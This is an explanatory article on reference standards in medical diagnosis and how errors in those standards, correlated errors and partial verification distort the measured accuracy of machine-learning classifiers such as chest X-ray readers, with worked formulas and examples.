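# Reference standards in medical diagnosis and the measured accuracy of machine-learning classifiers

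## What is a reference standard, and how is a diagnostic program scored against it?

A reference standard is the method that a study of a medical test uses to decide who has a disease. It may be a biopsy, a blood culture, a CT scan, a year of follow-up or the joint opinion of several doctors. Researchers apply the test and the reference standard to the same people and count how often the two results match. Many of the tests now under study are machine-learning classifiers, programs that learn from labelled examples to sort new cases, such as chest X-rays, into those with a disease and those without. Researchers score a classifier the same way they score a blood test, and the score depends just as much on the reference standard.

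### Terms

Medical researchers use standard names for the parts of a diagnostic accuracy study. Cohen, Korevaar and colleagues (2016) define them in *STARD 2015 guidelines for reporting diagnostic accuracy studies*, a commentary on the STARD checklist for authors. The *index test* is the test under evaluation. The *target condition* is the disease or state that the index test should detect. The *reference standard* is the best available method for establishing whether the target condition is present.

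The reference standard is the best available test, but it is "rarely perfectly accurate", as White, Langendam and colleagues (2026) write in *When and how to replace a new reference standard for medical tests*. They screened 5,396 studies for methods of deciding when a better test should replace the existing standard, and found 13 that addressed the question.

The meaning of *gold standard* is less settled. Cohen and colleagues reserve the term for a reference standard that makes no errors. The HTA Glossary, written for people who assess health technologies, lists it as a synonym for *reference standard*. Clinicians mostly use it for the method their specialty accepts as the best available, knowing that the method makes errors. This is the safer meaning to assume when a paper doesn't define the term.

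*Ground truth* is the machine-learning term for the labels that developers train a model on or score it against. Tejani, Klontzas and Gatti (2024), in *Checklist for Artificial Intelligence in Medical Imaging (CLAIM)*, trace the term to meteorology, where it means what an observer sees on the ground rather than what an instrument detects from a distance. They ask authors to write "reference standard" instead, partly to match STARD and partly because "ground truth" suggests that the absolute truth is known, when a medical label may be uncertain. They also advise against "gold standard", for the weaker reason that many economies have abandoned the gold standard.

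Mermel (2021), in *Evaluation of artificial intelligence on a reference standard based on subjective interpretation*, argues that a study whose comparison method falls short of a reference standard should report only agreement and not use the terms accuracy, sensitivity and specificity. *The Estimand Framework in Diagnostic Accuracy Studies* (2025) goes further and says that because researchers can seldom establish the target condition with certainty, a study "can only answer how well the index test and reference standard agree". On that view, every published sensitivity is a measure of agreement, and how well it reflects accuracy depends on how good the reference standard was.

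### The two-by-two table

Suppose 1,000 people have a chest X-ray, and a program reads all the X-rays. All 1,000 also receive the reference standard, which finds the target condition in 100 of them.

| | Reference standard positive | Reference standard negative | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Program positive** | 80 (true positives) | 90 (false positives) | 170 |
| **Program negative** | 20 (false negatives) | 810 (true negatives) | 830 |
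| **Total** | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

Sensitivity is the share of people with the target condition whom the program calls positive (80 of 100, or 80%). Specificity is the share of people without it whom the program calls negative (810 of 900, or 90%). Both are calculated down the columns of the table. The predictive values are calculated along the rows and give the chance that a positive or negative result is correct, which is what a patient would want to know. Of the 170 people with a positive result, 80 have the condition, so the positive predictive value is 47%. Of the 830 with a negative result, 810 do not have it, so the negative predictive value is 97.6%. The program is right about 890 people in all, or 89%, but a program that called everybody healthy would be right about 900.

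Predictive values depend on prevalence, the share of the people tested who have the condition. In this example, prevalence is 10%. If it were 1%, the same sensitivity and specificity would produce 8 true positives and 99 false positives, and the positive predictive value would drop to about 7%. Hall (2026), in *Comparative Radiology Study Reveals ‘Significant Variability’ with AI CXR Software*, describes a test by Ahmed Maiter and colleagues of seven commercial programs on the chest X-rays of 5,235 patients in Sheffield, 1.4% of whom had a lung cancer visible on the image. The programs' positive predictive values ranged from 1.5% to 28.4%. Sensitivity and specificity are calculated without using prevalence, but they can still differ between clinics because patients differ in how advanced their disease is and in what other conditions they have.

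The reference standard alone determines which column a person belongs in. Moving one person from the left column to the right changes both sensitivity and specificity, even though the program's output is the same.

### Thresholds, AUC and kappa

Most classifiers output a score, and someone has to choose the threshold above which it counts as positive. *Performance of a deep-learning algorithm for referable thoracic abnormalities on chest radiographs* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2021) evaluated a program from the South Korean company Lunit that gives each X-ray an abnormality score from 0 to 100%. The study used a threshold of 15%, which had given a sensitivity of 95% on the developer's own data. Lowering a threshold catches more disease but also flags more healthy people, so sensitivity rises and specificity falls.

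A receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots the trade-off between sensitivity and specificity at every possible threshold. The area under the curve (AUC) is the chance that a randomly chosen person with the condition gets a higher score than a randomly chosen person without it. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and an AUC of 1 is perfect ranking. The AUC doesn't depend on the choice of threshold, but it does depend on the reference standard, which determines who counts as having the condition.

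Kappa measures how much two readers agree beyond what chance would produce. Suppose two radiologists each call 10 of 100 X-rays abnormal. If each picked those 10 at random, they would still agree on about 82 X-rays, because both would call most of them normal. Now suppose they actually agree on 94. Kappa is the agreement above chance divided by the most it could have been, which is (94 − 82) / (100 − 82), or 0.67. This looks much less impressive than the raw agreement of 94%.

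### Labels in training and labels in testing

Labels enter machine learning twice. In training, developers feed a program many cases with the answers attached and adjust its internal weights until its outputs fit those answers. Later they test the finished program on cases that it has not met, and fill in the two-by-two table. (Between the two comes a tuning stage, which computer scientists often call "validation". Tejani and colleagues discourage the word, because doctors take it to mean a check against what is true.)

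Researchers use the term "reference standard" for both training labels and test labels, which blurs the distinction between them. *Deep learning workflow in radiology* (Montagnon, Cerny and colleagues, 2020) describes it as the knowledge the model is expected to learn, which is a training label. Tejani and colleagues describe it as the benchmark for measuring performance, which is a test label.

Errors in training labels can make the program worse. Ma, Hou and colleagues (*Benchmarking Real-World Medical Image Classification with Noisy Labels*, 2025) explain that a neural network may fit incorrect labels as well as correct ones and then do badly on new cases. They tested ten published remedies on seven medical image datasets and found that performance fell substantially when there were many errors or when the errors came from real annotation.

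The harm done by label errors depends on their pattern. Li, Ming and colleagues (2026), in *GreenRFM*, trained a program to read CT scans using labels that a language model had extracted from radiologists' reports. It reached an AUC of 0.874, against 0.858 for the same program trained on curated labels. They then deliberately introduced errors into the labels. Replacing every "uncertain" label with a random answer lowered the AUC from 0.856 to 0.770. Flipping 40% of labels at random lowered it to 0.529, barely better than guessing, and flipping all of them gave 0.135, which means the program had learned to rank cases largely in reverse. A network fits a pattern across thousands of cases, so it can tolerate a fair number of wrong labels as long as the labels still tend to be correct.

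An error in a test label makes the program's score wrong without changing the program itself. If the pathologist labelling a case misses a cancer that the program flags, the program's correct finding counts as a false positive. If both miss the cancer, the case counts as a true negative, and the score reflects neither mistake. A larger test set narrows the margin of error around the score but doesn't correct for the wrong labels.

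Bad test labels can also make a program look better than it is. *Neyman-Pearson multiclass classification under label noise via empirical likelihood* (2026) cites an estimate that roughly 5% of labels in real-world datasets are wrong, and warns that a model trained on such labels can look substantially better when scored against them than it would on clean data. For example, if the radiologists who labelled both the training and the test images tend to overlook nodules behind the heart, a program that has learned to overlook them too will be marked correct. *Evaluation Sovereignty in Metadata-Driven Classification* (2026) points out that research on imperfect labels has focused mostly on making models more robust, and much less on whether the reported scores can be trusted.

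### An erring standard and a different target condition

A reference standard is wrong when its result is incorrect for the study's target condition. Two studies can also get different numbers because they chose different target conditions, even if neither standard is wrong.

The Sheffield comparison contains an example of each. According to *Commercial AI varies in lung cancer detection*, a 2026 HealthManagement report on the study, hospital specialists confirmed lung cancer in 1.6% of the patients, or about 84 people. In 72 of them the tumour was visible on the X-ray in hindsight, and Maiter and colleagues scored the programs on those 72. The most sensitive program found 56 of them, or 77.8%. If the target condition had been any lung cancer, the same program's sensitivity would have been between 67% and 81% of about 84 patients, depending on how many of the dozen or so invisible tumours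 it flagged. Visible cancer is the fair target for judging how well software reads an X-ray, but a patient who wants to know how much an all-clear lowers their chance of having cancer needs the figure for any cancer.

The radiologists' original reports, by contrast, were a fallible standard for visible cancer. The radiologists had reported a tumour in 43 of the 72 patients (59.7%). A study that used those reports as its reference standard would have classified the other 29 as cancer-free and counted a false positive each time a program found a tumour in one of them.

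Which reference standard is appropriate can depend on what the program is meant to detect. Kim and colleagues applied the Lunit program to chest X-rays from 5,887 people at health-screening clinics who had also had a chest CT. Radiologists guided by the CT found an abnormality needing further attention in 618 people, and against that standard the program was 69.6% sensitive and 74.0% specific. Three other radiologists then read the X-rays of those 618 people without the CT, and at least one of them saw an abnormality in 405. Against this second standard, sensitivity was 82.7% and specificity 73.2%. The software, threshold and people were the same, but the second standard reclassified 213 people from abnormal to normal. The published percentages imply that the program had flagged about 95 of them, who went from true positives to false positives. If the target condition is an abnormality in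 the chest, the second standard missed about a third of the cases, but if it is an abnormality that a radiologist can see on an X-ray, the CT-guided standard included people who did not have it. Those 95 results are hard to dismiss as noise, because the program flagged about 45% of the people whose abnormalities none of the three readers saw, compared with 26% of the people whom the CT-guided readers had cleared.

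The same diagnostic label can also mean different things in different places. Li and colleagues found that when Chinese radiologists reread CT scans labeled "hiatal hernia" (part of the stomach pushing up through the diaphragm) in a public dataset, they considered only 33.9% of them reportable by local practice. Some illnesses have no clear boundary. Bachmann, Jüni and colleagues (2005) used the example of carpal tunnel syndrome, a nerve complaint of the wrist, in *Consequences of different diagnostic ‘gold standards’ in test accuracy research*. When an illness is defined by little more than a list of signs and symptoms, experts can disagree about who has it and which standard is adequate, and there is no neutral way to tell whether a given standard is wrong or describes a slightly different illness.

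### The main kinds of reference standard

Researchers may have several methods for diagnosing the same disease, and these do not always agree. Some are less accurate, and others detect the disease at a different stage. Cohen and colleagues note, for example, that a scan can show a disease that a clinical event later confirms.

| Standard | What it observes | Who can receive it | Time to an answer | Typical error |
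|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autopsy | Organs and tissue after death | People who have died, usually with the family's consent | Days to months after death | Counts disease that never did harm; the dead differ from the living patients whom the test is for |
| Histology | Tissue under a microscope | Patients with a biopsy or an operation | Days | The sample misses the diseased part; pathologists disagree |
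| Genetic test | Variants in DNA | Almost anyone who can give blood or saliva | Days to weeks | Variants of unknown meaning; carriers who never fall ill |
| Laboratory test | A substance or microbe in a sample | Most patients who can give the sample | Minutes to weeks | Too little of the microbe in the sample; contamination; a debatable cut-off |
| Better scan | The same organ in finer detail | Patients with a reason to be scanned | Hours to weeks | Harmless findings count as disease; readers still differ |
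| Follow-up | Whether disease shows itself later | Anyone who stays in contact | Months to years | Disease that began after the test; slow disease that never surfaces; lost patients |
| Expert panel | Records, images and test results together | Anyone with an adequate record | Hours of expert time, once the records are complete | Experts disagree, or share the index test's mistakes when they use the same image |

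The methods that show disease most directly tend to be usable in the fewest patients. Montagnon and colleagues note that histology limits a study to patients already selected for biopsy or surgery. Kim and colleagues note that, outside their unusual study group, patients who have a chest X-ray seldom also have a CT scan unless the X-ray looked suspicious. An expert panel can assess almost any patient, and a review by Kellerhuis, Jenniskens and colleagues describes panels as a common choice when no reference test exists. Many studies therefore combine methods. Patients in whom the index test (the one being evaluated) shows a lesion have a biopsy and the rest have follow-up, so the index test result determines which reference standard each patient gets.

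## How do errors in the reference standard change the measured numbers?

All of these methods make errors, so a study that scores a program against one of them measures the program's *apparent accuracy*. *Measuring Diagnostic Test Performance Using Imperfect Reference Tests* (Obradović, 2022) defines apparent sensitivity as the chance that the test being evaluated is positive in a person who tests positive on the reference standard, whether or not that person has the disease. Apparent specificity is the chance that the test is negative in a person who tests negative on the reference standard. If the reference standard is perfect, the apparent and true figures are the same. Otherwise, the gap between them depends on how often the standard errs, how common the disease is, and whether the program errs on the same patients.

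The mathematics dates back to at least 1966, when Gart and Buck, in *Comparison of a Screening Test and a Reference Test in Epidemiologic Studies*, worked with apparent sensitivity and specificity under the names co-positivity and co-negativity. Staquet, Rozencweig and colleagues (1981) warned that with an imperfect reference, prevalence becomes "a variable of prominent importance" even for sensitivity.

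### Independent errors

The simplest assumption is that the program and the reference standard err independently given the disease state. The program is then equally likely to miss a person with the disease whether or not the standard also missed them, and equally likely to raise a false alarm about a healthy person whether or not the standard also did. Sherwin (2022), in *Correcting Diagnostic Test Sensitivity and Specificity for Patient Misclassifications*, considers this assumption reasonable when the two tests work by different mechanisms.

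The formulas need five quantities:

| Symbol | Meaning | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|
| p | Prevalence | 0.10 |
| Se | True sensitivity of the program | 0.95 |
| Sp | True specificity of the program | 0.95 |
| SeR | Sensitivity of the reference standard | 0.80 |
| SpR | Specificity of the reference standard | 0.98 |

The people whom the standard calls positive are a mixture. Some have the disease, and they make up p × SeR of everyone tested. The others are healthy people whom the standard got wrong, and they make up (1 − p) × (1 − SpR). The program flags a share Se of the diseased people and a share 1 − Sp of the healthy ones. Dividing the people it flags by everyone the standard calls positive gives:

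Apparent sensitivity = [p × SeR × Se + (1 − p) × (1 − SpR) × (1 − Sp)] / [p × SeR + (1 − p) × (1 − SpR)]

The people whom the standard calls negative are healthy people it classified correctly and diseased people it missed, so by the same steps:

Apparent specificity = [(1 − p) × SpR × Sp + p × (1 − SeR) × (1 − Se)] / [(1 − p) × SpR + p × (1 − SeR)]

Subtil, Oliveira and Pacheco (2016) derive these expressions from probabilities in *The cost of not having a perfect reference in diagnostic accuracy studies*. Sherwin derives them from patient counts and shows that his results match those of Gart and Buck and of Staquet and colleagues.

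Counts are easier to follow. Suppose 10,000 people take both tests, and 1,000 of them have the disease.

| True state | Reference standard | People | Program positive | Program negative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diseased | Positive | 800 | 760 | 40 |
| Diseased | Negative | 200 | 190 | 10 |
| Healthy | Positive | 180 | 9 | 171 |
| Healthy | Negative | 8,820 | 441 | 8,379 |

The researchers see only the reference results, not who actually has the disease. They count 980 people as diseased, of whom the program flagged 769, and report a sensitivity of 78.5%. They count 9,020 as healthy, of whom the program cleared 8,389, and report a specificity of 93.0%. The study records 211 misses, but the program actually missed 50 people. Of the recorded misses, 171 were healthy people whom the program correctly cleared but the reference standard wrongly labeled as diseased.

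### Why prevalence decides which number suffers

Subtil and colleagues also give a formula for the size of the gap. The loss in measured sensitivity equals Youden's index (the program's sensitivity plus its specificity minus 1) multiplied by the share of the standard's positive results that are wrong. In the example, Youden's index is 0.90 and 180 of the standard's 980 positive results are wrong (18.4%), so measured sensitivity falls by 16.5 points. The loss in measured specificity equals Youden's index multiplied by the share of the standard's negative results that are wrong. That share is 200 of 9,020 (2.2%), so measured specificity falls by 2 points.

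False positives in the reference standard lower the program's measured sensitivity, and false negatives lower its measured specificity. If the standard never gives a false positive, the measured sensitivity is correct no matter how many cases the standard misses.

Those two shares depend on prevalence. When a disease is rare, most people tested are healthy, so even a small false-positive rate makes a large fraction of the positive results false. When a disease is common, missed cases make up a larger share of the negative results. The table shows the formulas' results for the same program and standard at five prevalences, with a flawless program for comparison.

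| Prevalence | Program, apparent sensitivity | Program, apparent specificity | Flawless program, apparent sensitivity | Flawless program, apparent specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 30.9% | 94.8% | 28.8% | 99.8% |
| 10% | 78.5% | 93.0% | 81.6% | 97.8% |
| 30% | 90.0% | 87.8% | 94.5% | 92.0% |
| 50% | 92.8% | 79.7% | 97.6% | 83.1% |
| 90% | 94.8% | 36.7% | 99.7% | 35.3% |

A developer who tests the program on a set that is half diseased would report a sensitivity of about 93% and a specificity of about 80%. A hospital that repeats the test on ordinary patients, one in ten of whom has the disease, would report about 78% and 93%. The program and its threshold are the same in both tests, though the hospital could easily conclude that the program had become less sensitive or that somebody had changed the threshold. With an imperfect reference standard, measured sensitivity, specificity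 and Youden's index all depend on prevalence. Foody (2023), in *Challenges in the real world use of classification accuracy metrics*, points out that researchers often choose these measures because they believe prevalence doesn't affect them.

### A perfect program scores below 100%

A classifier that makes no errors disagrees with the reference standard only where the standard is wrong. Its measured sensitivity therefore equals the standard's positive predictive value, and its measured specificity equals the standard's negative predictive value. If the standard has 80% sensitivity and 98% specificity, and 10% of patients have the disease, the classifier's measured sensitivity is 81.6% and its measured specificity is 97.8%.

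In *Impact of Label Noise from Large Language Models Generated Annotations*, Chavoshi, Trivedi and colleagues (2025) simulated the effect of label errors when a language model extracts the labels from radiologists' reports, an increasingly common method. They gave a perfect program 10,000 cases at 10% prevalence. When the labels had perfect sensitivity and 90% specificity, the program appeared about 53% sensitive. (The paper's abstract gives this figure for a label specificity of 95%, but the formula gives 69% there.) At 90% prevalence, labels with 90% sensitivity and perfect specificity made the program appear about 53% specific. They advise anyone labelling a rare finding to work hardest on avoiding false positives.

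Even a small error rate in the reference standard can lower a test's measured accuracy. In *The effect of uncertainty in patient classification on diagnostic performance estimations*, McHugh, Snyder and Yager (2019) simulated 100 diseased and 100 healthy patients and reversed 5% of the reference labels at random. The test's AUC fell from 0.977 to 0.940, its sensitivity from 97.0% to 92.9% and its specificity from 85.0% to 79.4%. They warn that a requirement such as 99% sensitivity can become almost impossible to meet, even for a perfect test. In the worked example, at 10% prevalence, a flawless program would appear 99% sensitive only if the reference standard's specificity were above 99.9%.

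A method can be accurate enough for treating patients but not accurate enough to evaluate a new test. Many doctors accepted throat cultures grown in their offices for diagnosing strep throat, but *Evaluating Rapid Tests for Streptococcal Pharyngitis* (Deneef, 1987) showed that a trial of a new rapid test needed more accurate cultures.

### When the program and the standard err on the same patients

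The errors in the standard described so far make the program look worse than it is. Subtil and colleagues show that this always happens when the program and the standard err independently, unless the standard is perfect in the relevant respect or the program is useless. But independence is often implausible. Faint tumours are harder for everyone to see than large ones, so two readers of any kind will tend to miss the same faint tumours. Two tests that use the same nasal swab will both fail if the swab missed the virus.

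Statisticians describe this with a covariance, which is the difference between how often two tests agree and how often they would agree by chance. Let d be the covariance among diseased people: the share of them whom both tests call positive, minus Se × SeR. Let h be the covariance among healthy people: the share of them whom both tests wrongly call positive, minus (1 − Sp) × (1 − SpR). Both are zero when errors are independent. Subtil and colleagues show that shared errors add one term to each formula:

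Added to apparent sensitivity: [p × d + (1 − p) × h] / (share whom the standard calls positive)

Added to apparent specificity: [p × d + (1 − p) × h] / (share whom the standard calls negative)

The covariances d and h have upper limits. In the example, both tests can be positive in at most 80% of diseased people, because the standard detects only 80% of them. If the tests' errors were independent, both would be positive in 0.95 × 0.80, or 76%, so d is at most 0.04. Both can be falsely positive in at most 2% of healthy people, compared with 0.1% if the errors were independent, so h is at most 0.019. At 10% prevalence, these limits give a numerator of 0.0211, or 211 people in 10,000. Dividing by the 980 people whom the standard calls positive adds 21.5 points to sensitivity, and dividing by the 9,020 whom it calls negative adds 2.3 points to specificity. The program's measured sensitivity therefore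 rises from 78.5% to 100% and its measured specificity from 93.0% to 95.3%, although the true values are still 95% for both.

Suppose, as an extreme case, that one tumour in five lies behind the heart, and that the radiologists who set the standard miss all of those and no others. The program finds every tumour elsewhere and three-quarters of the ones behind the heart. It then misses 5% of all tumours, but the study records no misses because the radiologists missed the same ones. More generally, *Understanding the effects of conditional dependence in research studies* (2016) found that the largest possible covariance between two tests comes from a hidden yes-or-no feature of the patient that has a very strong effect on both.

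The errors could also overlap less than chance would predict, for example when the tests detect different subgroups of patients, a case Subtil and colleagues mention. This makes little difference in the worked example, because errors this rare hardly overlap by chance anyway. With the least possible overlap, the program would appear 76.5% sensitive and 92.8% specific. Its apparent sensitivity can therefore range from 76.5% to 100%, and the independence formula gives a value close to the bottom of that range.

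A small overlap between the program's errors and the reference standard's reduces the underestimate of sensitivity but does not eliminate it. Measured sensitivity matches true sensitivity only when the overlap is about three-quarters of the way from the chance level to the maximum. Obradović credits Deneef with showing that positively correlated errors can raise measured accuracy above true accuracy. According to Obradović, Valenstein (1990) concluded in *Evaluating diagnostic tests with imperfect standards* that highly correlated errors exaggerate accuracy and slightly correlated errors can raise or lower it, but did not define "highly".

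Walter, Macaskill and colleagues (2012), in *Effect of dependent errors in the assessment of diagnostic or screening test*, showed that the direction of the bias also depends on prevalence. They considered a test and a standard that were each 80% sensitive and 80% specific, with moderately correlated errors. Measured sensitivity was too low at low prevalence and too high at high prevalence, and the reverse was true of specificity. With a correlation of 0.5 between the errors, the formulas give an apparent sensitivity of 69% at 10% prevalence and 89% at 90% prevalence. Apparent sensitivity equals the true value when a third of the people are ill.

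Errors in the reference standard can lower a program's measured sensitivity even when the program and the standard share as many errors as possible. If the standard gives more false positives than the program does, the program must call some of those cases negative, and these count as misses. For a program with 95% sensitivity and specificity at 10% prevalence, Chavoshi and colleagues found that once the standard's specificity dropped below 95%, measured sensitivity was below the true figure even with the most favourable overlap in errors.

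### How large are shared errors in practice?

*A Meta-Analysis of Typhoid Diagnostic Accuracy Studies* includes a constructed example in which prevalence is 20% and the reference test finds only half of typhoid cases but never gives a false positive. A new test with a true sensitivity of 80% appears 80% sensitive if its errors are independent of the reference test's. If the two tests' errors have a correlation of 0.4 among people with typhoid, the new test appears 96% sensitive.

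A correlation of that size is realistic. In Kim and colleagues' health-screening data, the Lunit program was much more likely to miss an abnormality when the radiologists could not see it on the X-ray. With the CT-guided reading as the truth, the correlation between the program's and the radiologists' readings of the 618 abnormal cases works out to about 0.39.

Rapid antigen tests for COVID-19 are an example outside imaging. Regulators required manufacturers to compare them with PCR, a laboratory test that also misses some infections. In the final results of the manufacturer's study of the BinaxNOW test, the antigen test missed 15.4% of the people who tested positive by PCR. Obradović reanalysed the data on the assumption that PCR detects 90% of infections and gives no false positives, and estimated the true miss rate at between 20% and 23.9%. Of every 100 infected people, PCR detects 90,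 and the antigen test misses about 14 of those. The upper figure assumes that the antigen test also misses all 10 people whom PCR missed, for a total of about 24. The lower figure assumes that it detects about four of those 10, the most the data allow. Assuming that the two tests miss infections independently of each other would have left the miss rate at 15.4%.

In some data, the dependence between a program's answers and the pathologists' answers can't be estimated at all. *Bayesian Uncertainty Quantification of Breast-Cancer Pathology AI Agreement* (Olayinka, 2026) estimates how often a fixed program would agree with a future pathologist about 1,144 selected locations on breast-cancer slides. For pathologists working without software suggestions, the estimate ranged from about 0.42 to 0.63, depending on the dependence assumed. These figures measure agreement rather than accuracy and come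 from only five patients, but the range is far wider than the margin of error a study would normally report.

### Why training makes shared errors likely

Unlike a blood test, a machine-learning classifier can learn the reference standard's errors, because developers train it to predict labels. Given enough examples, it learns to estimate the chance that a labeller would call an image positive, which may differ from the chance that the patient has the disease.

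Random labelling errors do little harm to the ranking of patients, because images that are more likely to show disease are still more likely to get a positive label. *On Symmetric Losses for Learning from Corrupted Labels* (2019) cites earlier work showing that the classifier with the best AUC on corrupted labels also has the best AUC on clean labels. *Learning from Binary Labels with Instance-Dependent Corruption* (2016) extends this result to a broad range of errors that depend on the case itself.

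Some labelling errors change the order in which a program ranks patients by their risk of disease. Suppose that a shadow behind the heart is cancer 90% of the time, but labellers recognise only one in ten of those cancers. They will give a positive label to about 9% of these images. Suppose also that a shadow in the open lung is cancer 30% of the time, and labellers nearly always recognise it. They will give a positive label to about 30% of those images. A program that learns these labels well will wrongly rank patients with the second kind of shadow above patients with the first. If the same kind of labellers mark the test set, their labels will support this ranking, so the measured accuracy won't reveal the error. More training data labelled this way would make the program reproduce the labellers' errors more closely.

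McHugh and colleagues separate the two kinds of error. Random *classification noise* shows up when the same doctor or a different one repeats the reading. *Reference bias*, in which the standard errs consistently on certain kinds of patient, can go unnoticed because several readers may agree and all be wrong. McHugh and colleagues think inflated scores are rare and arise only when both the test and the standard have little noise, since noise reduces the agreement between them. This objection is fair where labels come from one hurried reading, but weaker for a program trained on thousands of labels, because training averages out much of the noise in them, and a panel of several readers averages out much of the noise in the test labels.

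Using more skilled labellers doesn't by itself fix the problem. *Reference Standards in Artificial Intelligence Detection of Apical Periodontitis*, a review of dental software, distinguishes a standard's accuracy from its independence. Experts who label the same X-ray that the program analyses may be accurate, but their labels are not independent of the image, and neither the experts nor the program can detect a lesion that the X-ray doesn't show.

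### Comparing two programs

An imperfect standard is largely fair to both programs in a comparison if they err independently of the standard. Each program's Youden index is multiplied by the same factor, which is the standard's positive predictive value plus its negative predictive value minus 1. In the example at 10% prevalence, the factor is 0.79. A formula in *Learning Only from Relevant Keywords and Unlabeled Documents* (2019) implies that the distance between the AUC and 0.5 is multiplied by the same factor. Two programs with true AUCs of 0.95 and 0.90 would therefore score about 0.86 and 0.82. The better program still scores higher, but the difference is smaller, so a study needs more patients to detect it.

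Sensitivity alone can mislead even here. At 1% prevalence, the program with 95% sensitivity and specificity appears 30.9% sensitive, and a flawless program appears 28.8% sensitive. Most of the standard's positive results are wrong at that prevalence, and the flawed program's false alarms count as correct when they coincide with the standard's. The flawless program's higher apparent specificity (99.8% against 94.8%) more than offsets its lower apparent sensitivity, but a reader who looked only at sensitivity would choose the wrong program.

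The ranking can fail completely when one program shares the standard's errors and the other doesn't. Let program A be the one in the worked example, with 95% for both measures and independent errors. Program B is worse on both, with a true sensitivity of 85% and specificity of 93%, but its developers trained it on labels from the same source as the test labels. At 10% prevalence the formulas give:

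| Program | True sensitivity / specificity | Overlap with the standard's errors | Apparent sensitivity | Apparent specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flawless | 100% / 100% | None | 81.6% | 97.8% |
| A | 95% / 95% | Chance | 78.5% | 93.0% |
| B | 85% / 93% | Halfway from chance to the maximum | 85.3% | 92.9% |
| B | 85% / 93% | Maximum | 100% | 94.5% |
| Exact copy of the standard | 80% / 98% | Complete | 100% | 100% |

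B scores higher than A on Youden's index once B's overlap with the standard is about 30% of the way from the level expected by chance to the maximum. At maximum overlap, B scores higher than A on both measures. The standard misses one case in five, yet a program that copies it exactly gets a perfect score, which is higher than the score of a program that makes no mistakes.

In simulations, *A general framework for comparative Bayesian meta-analysis of diagnostic studies* found that an imperfect standard usually caused limited bias in the difference between two tests' sensitivities or specificities. The bias was strong only when one test's errors were strongly correlated with the standard's and the other test's were uncorrelated. Expressing the comparison as an odds ratio increased the bias, which then occurred even with uncorrelated errors. Olayinka compared the answers that the same five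 readers gave with and without software suggestions. The difference in agreement stayed near zero under most assumptions. But in simulations where the software's link with the readers differed between the two conditions, his main models' estimates of the difference were off by more than two percentage points, and their 95% intervals never contained the true value.

Two programs trained on the same labels may well share the standard's errors to a similar degree, so comparing them is safer. The risk is greatest when one program was trained on radiologists' readings, the other was trained on biopsy results, and both are tested against radiologists' readings. The second program may find cancers that radiologists miss, and each would be counted as a false positive. Existing correction formulas help little here because most assume independent errors. *Comparative diagnostic accuracy studies with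 an imperfect reference standard* found that every method it tried performed poorly when the errors were correlated.

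## What happens when only some patients receive the best test?

Many people who are tested don't receive the reference standard, although the calculations so far assumed that everyone did. A positron emission tomography (PET) scan can show spots where an oesophageal cancer may have spread, and a doctor can take tissue from those spots, but a clear scan shows nowhere to take tissue from. Other reference standards are too dangerous to give to people who are probably healthy. Some patients don't turn up. *Verification problems in diagnostic accuracy studies* (de Groot, Bossuyt and colleagues, 2011) describes a prostate cancer study in which 145 of 1,000 men qualified for the reference standard and 54 of them never had it, for unknown reasons.

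*Partial verification* means that some people receive the reference standard and the rest receive nothing. In *differential verification*, the rest receive a different standard, usually a less exact one. Both distort a program's measured accuracy even if every biopsy is read correctly.

### Counting only the people who had a biopsy

Suppose the program from the first two-by-two table, with 80% sensitivity and 90% specificity, looks for cancer in 1,000 people, 100 of whom have it. It flags 170 people and clears 830. Doctors biopsy everyone it flags and a random one in ten of those it clears.

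| Program's result | People | Biopsies | Cancer | No cancer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Positive** | 170 | 170 | 80 | 90 |
| **Negative** | 830 | 83 | 2 | 81 |

Of the 253 people who had a biopsy, 82 had cancer, and the program flagged 80 of them. A researcher who counts only people with a biopsy therefore reports a sensitivity of 97.6%. The program cleared 81 of the 171 people without cancer in this group, so the reported specificity is 47.4%. The program actually misses one cancer in five, but 18 of the 20 people whose cancers it missed never had a biopsy and so were not counted. The count also omits 729 of the 810 people without cancer whom the program cleared. If the doctors had biopsied only the people it flagged, the same calculation would have given a sensitivity of 100% and a specificity of zero.

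The predictive values do not change. Cancer was found in 47% of the flagged people, and 97.6% of the biopsied people with a negative result were healthy, the same percentages as in the full group. De Groot and colleagues point out that this holds only when the program's result alone determines who gets the reference standard.

Studies that include only patients who had a biopsy can make a test look less specific than it is. Breast MRI had a reputation for low specificity for a couple of decades. *Sample size calculation for data reliability and diagnostic performance* (Monti, Ambrogi and Sardanelli, 2024) traces this belief to reports from the 1990s that included only a few cases, all sent on to biopsy. Women whose lesions looked harmless on the scan had no biopsy, so the studies left out many of the cases that MRI had correctly judged benign.

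### Reweighting the results

Begg and Greenes developed one of the earliest corrections. The method lets each person with a biopsy stand for everyone who had the same result from the program:

Weight = people with that result / people with that result who had the reference standard

In the example, each flagged person has a weight of 170/170, or 1, and each cleared person has a weight of 830/83, or 10. The 2 missed cancers count as 20 and the 81 correct all-clears count as 810. Sensitivity is then 80 / (80 + 20), or 80%, and specificity is 810 / (810 + 90), or 90%, which are the true values.

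Correcting for verification bias can reverse a conclusion. *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate* (Cronin and Vickers, 2008) gives an example in which 75 of 100 patients with an abnormal scan have a biopsy, as do 40 of 400 with a normal scan. The biopsies find disease in 50 of the 75 and 5 of the 40. The scan appears 91% sensitive and 58% specific without correction, and 57% sensitive and 91% specific with it.

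Reweighting assumes that, among people with the same result from the program, those who had a biopsy were chosen at random, but doctors rarely choose that way. If they had picked some of the 83 cleared people because of a lump, and had found 5 cancers instead of 2, reweighting would give an estimate of 50 missed cancers, more than twice the real number, and a sensitivity of 62%. If the researchers recorded who had a lump, they could calculate separate weights for people with and without one. When many such factors matter, de Groot and colleagues recommend *multiple imputation*, which predicts each missing biopsy result several times from everything known about the patient and combines the results so that the margin of error includes the uncertainty in the predictions.

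Neither method can correct for an unrecorded reason why some patients had a biopsy and others didn't, and nobody can tell from the data whether there was one. *Anticipating missing reference standard data when planning diagnostic accuracy studies* (Naaktgeboren, de Groot and colleagues, 2016) suggests calculating how far the accuracy estimates could move if all the people with missing results had the disease, or if none did. In the example, 747 people had no biopsy. If none of them had cancer, the program's sensitivity would be 97.6%, and if all of them did, it would be 9.7%. Nobody would believe the lower figure, but the width of the range shows how much the corrected estimate depends on what is assumed about the people without biopsies.

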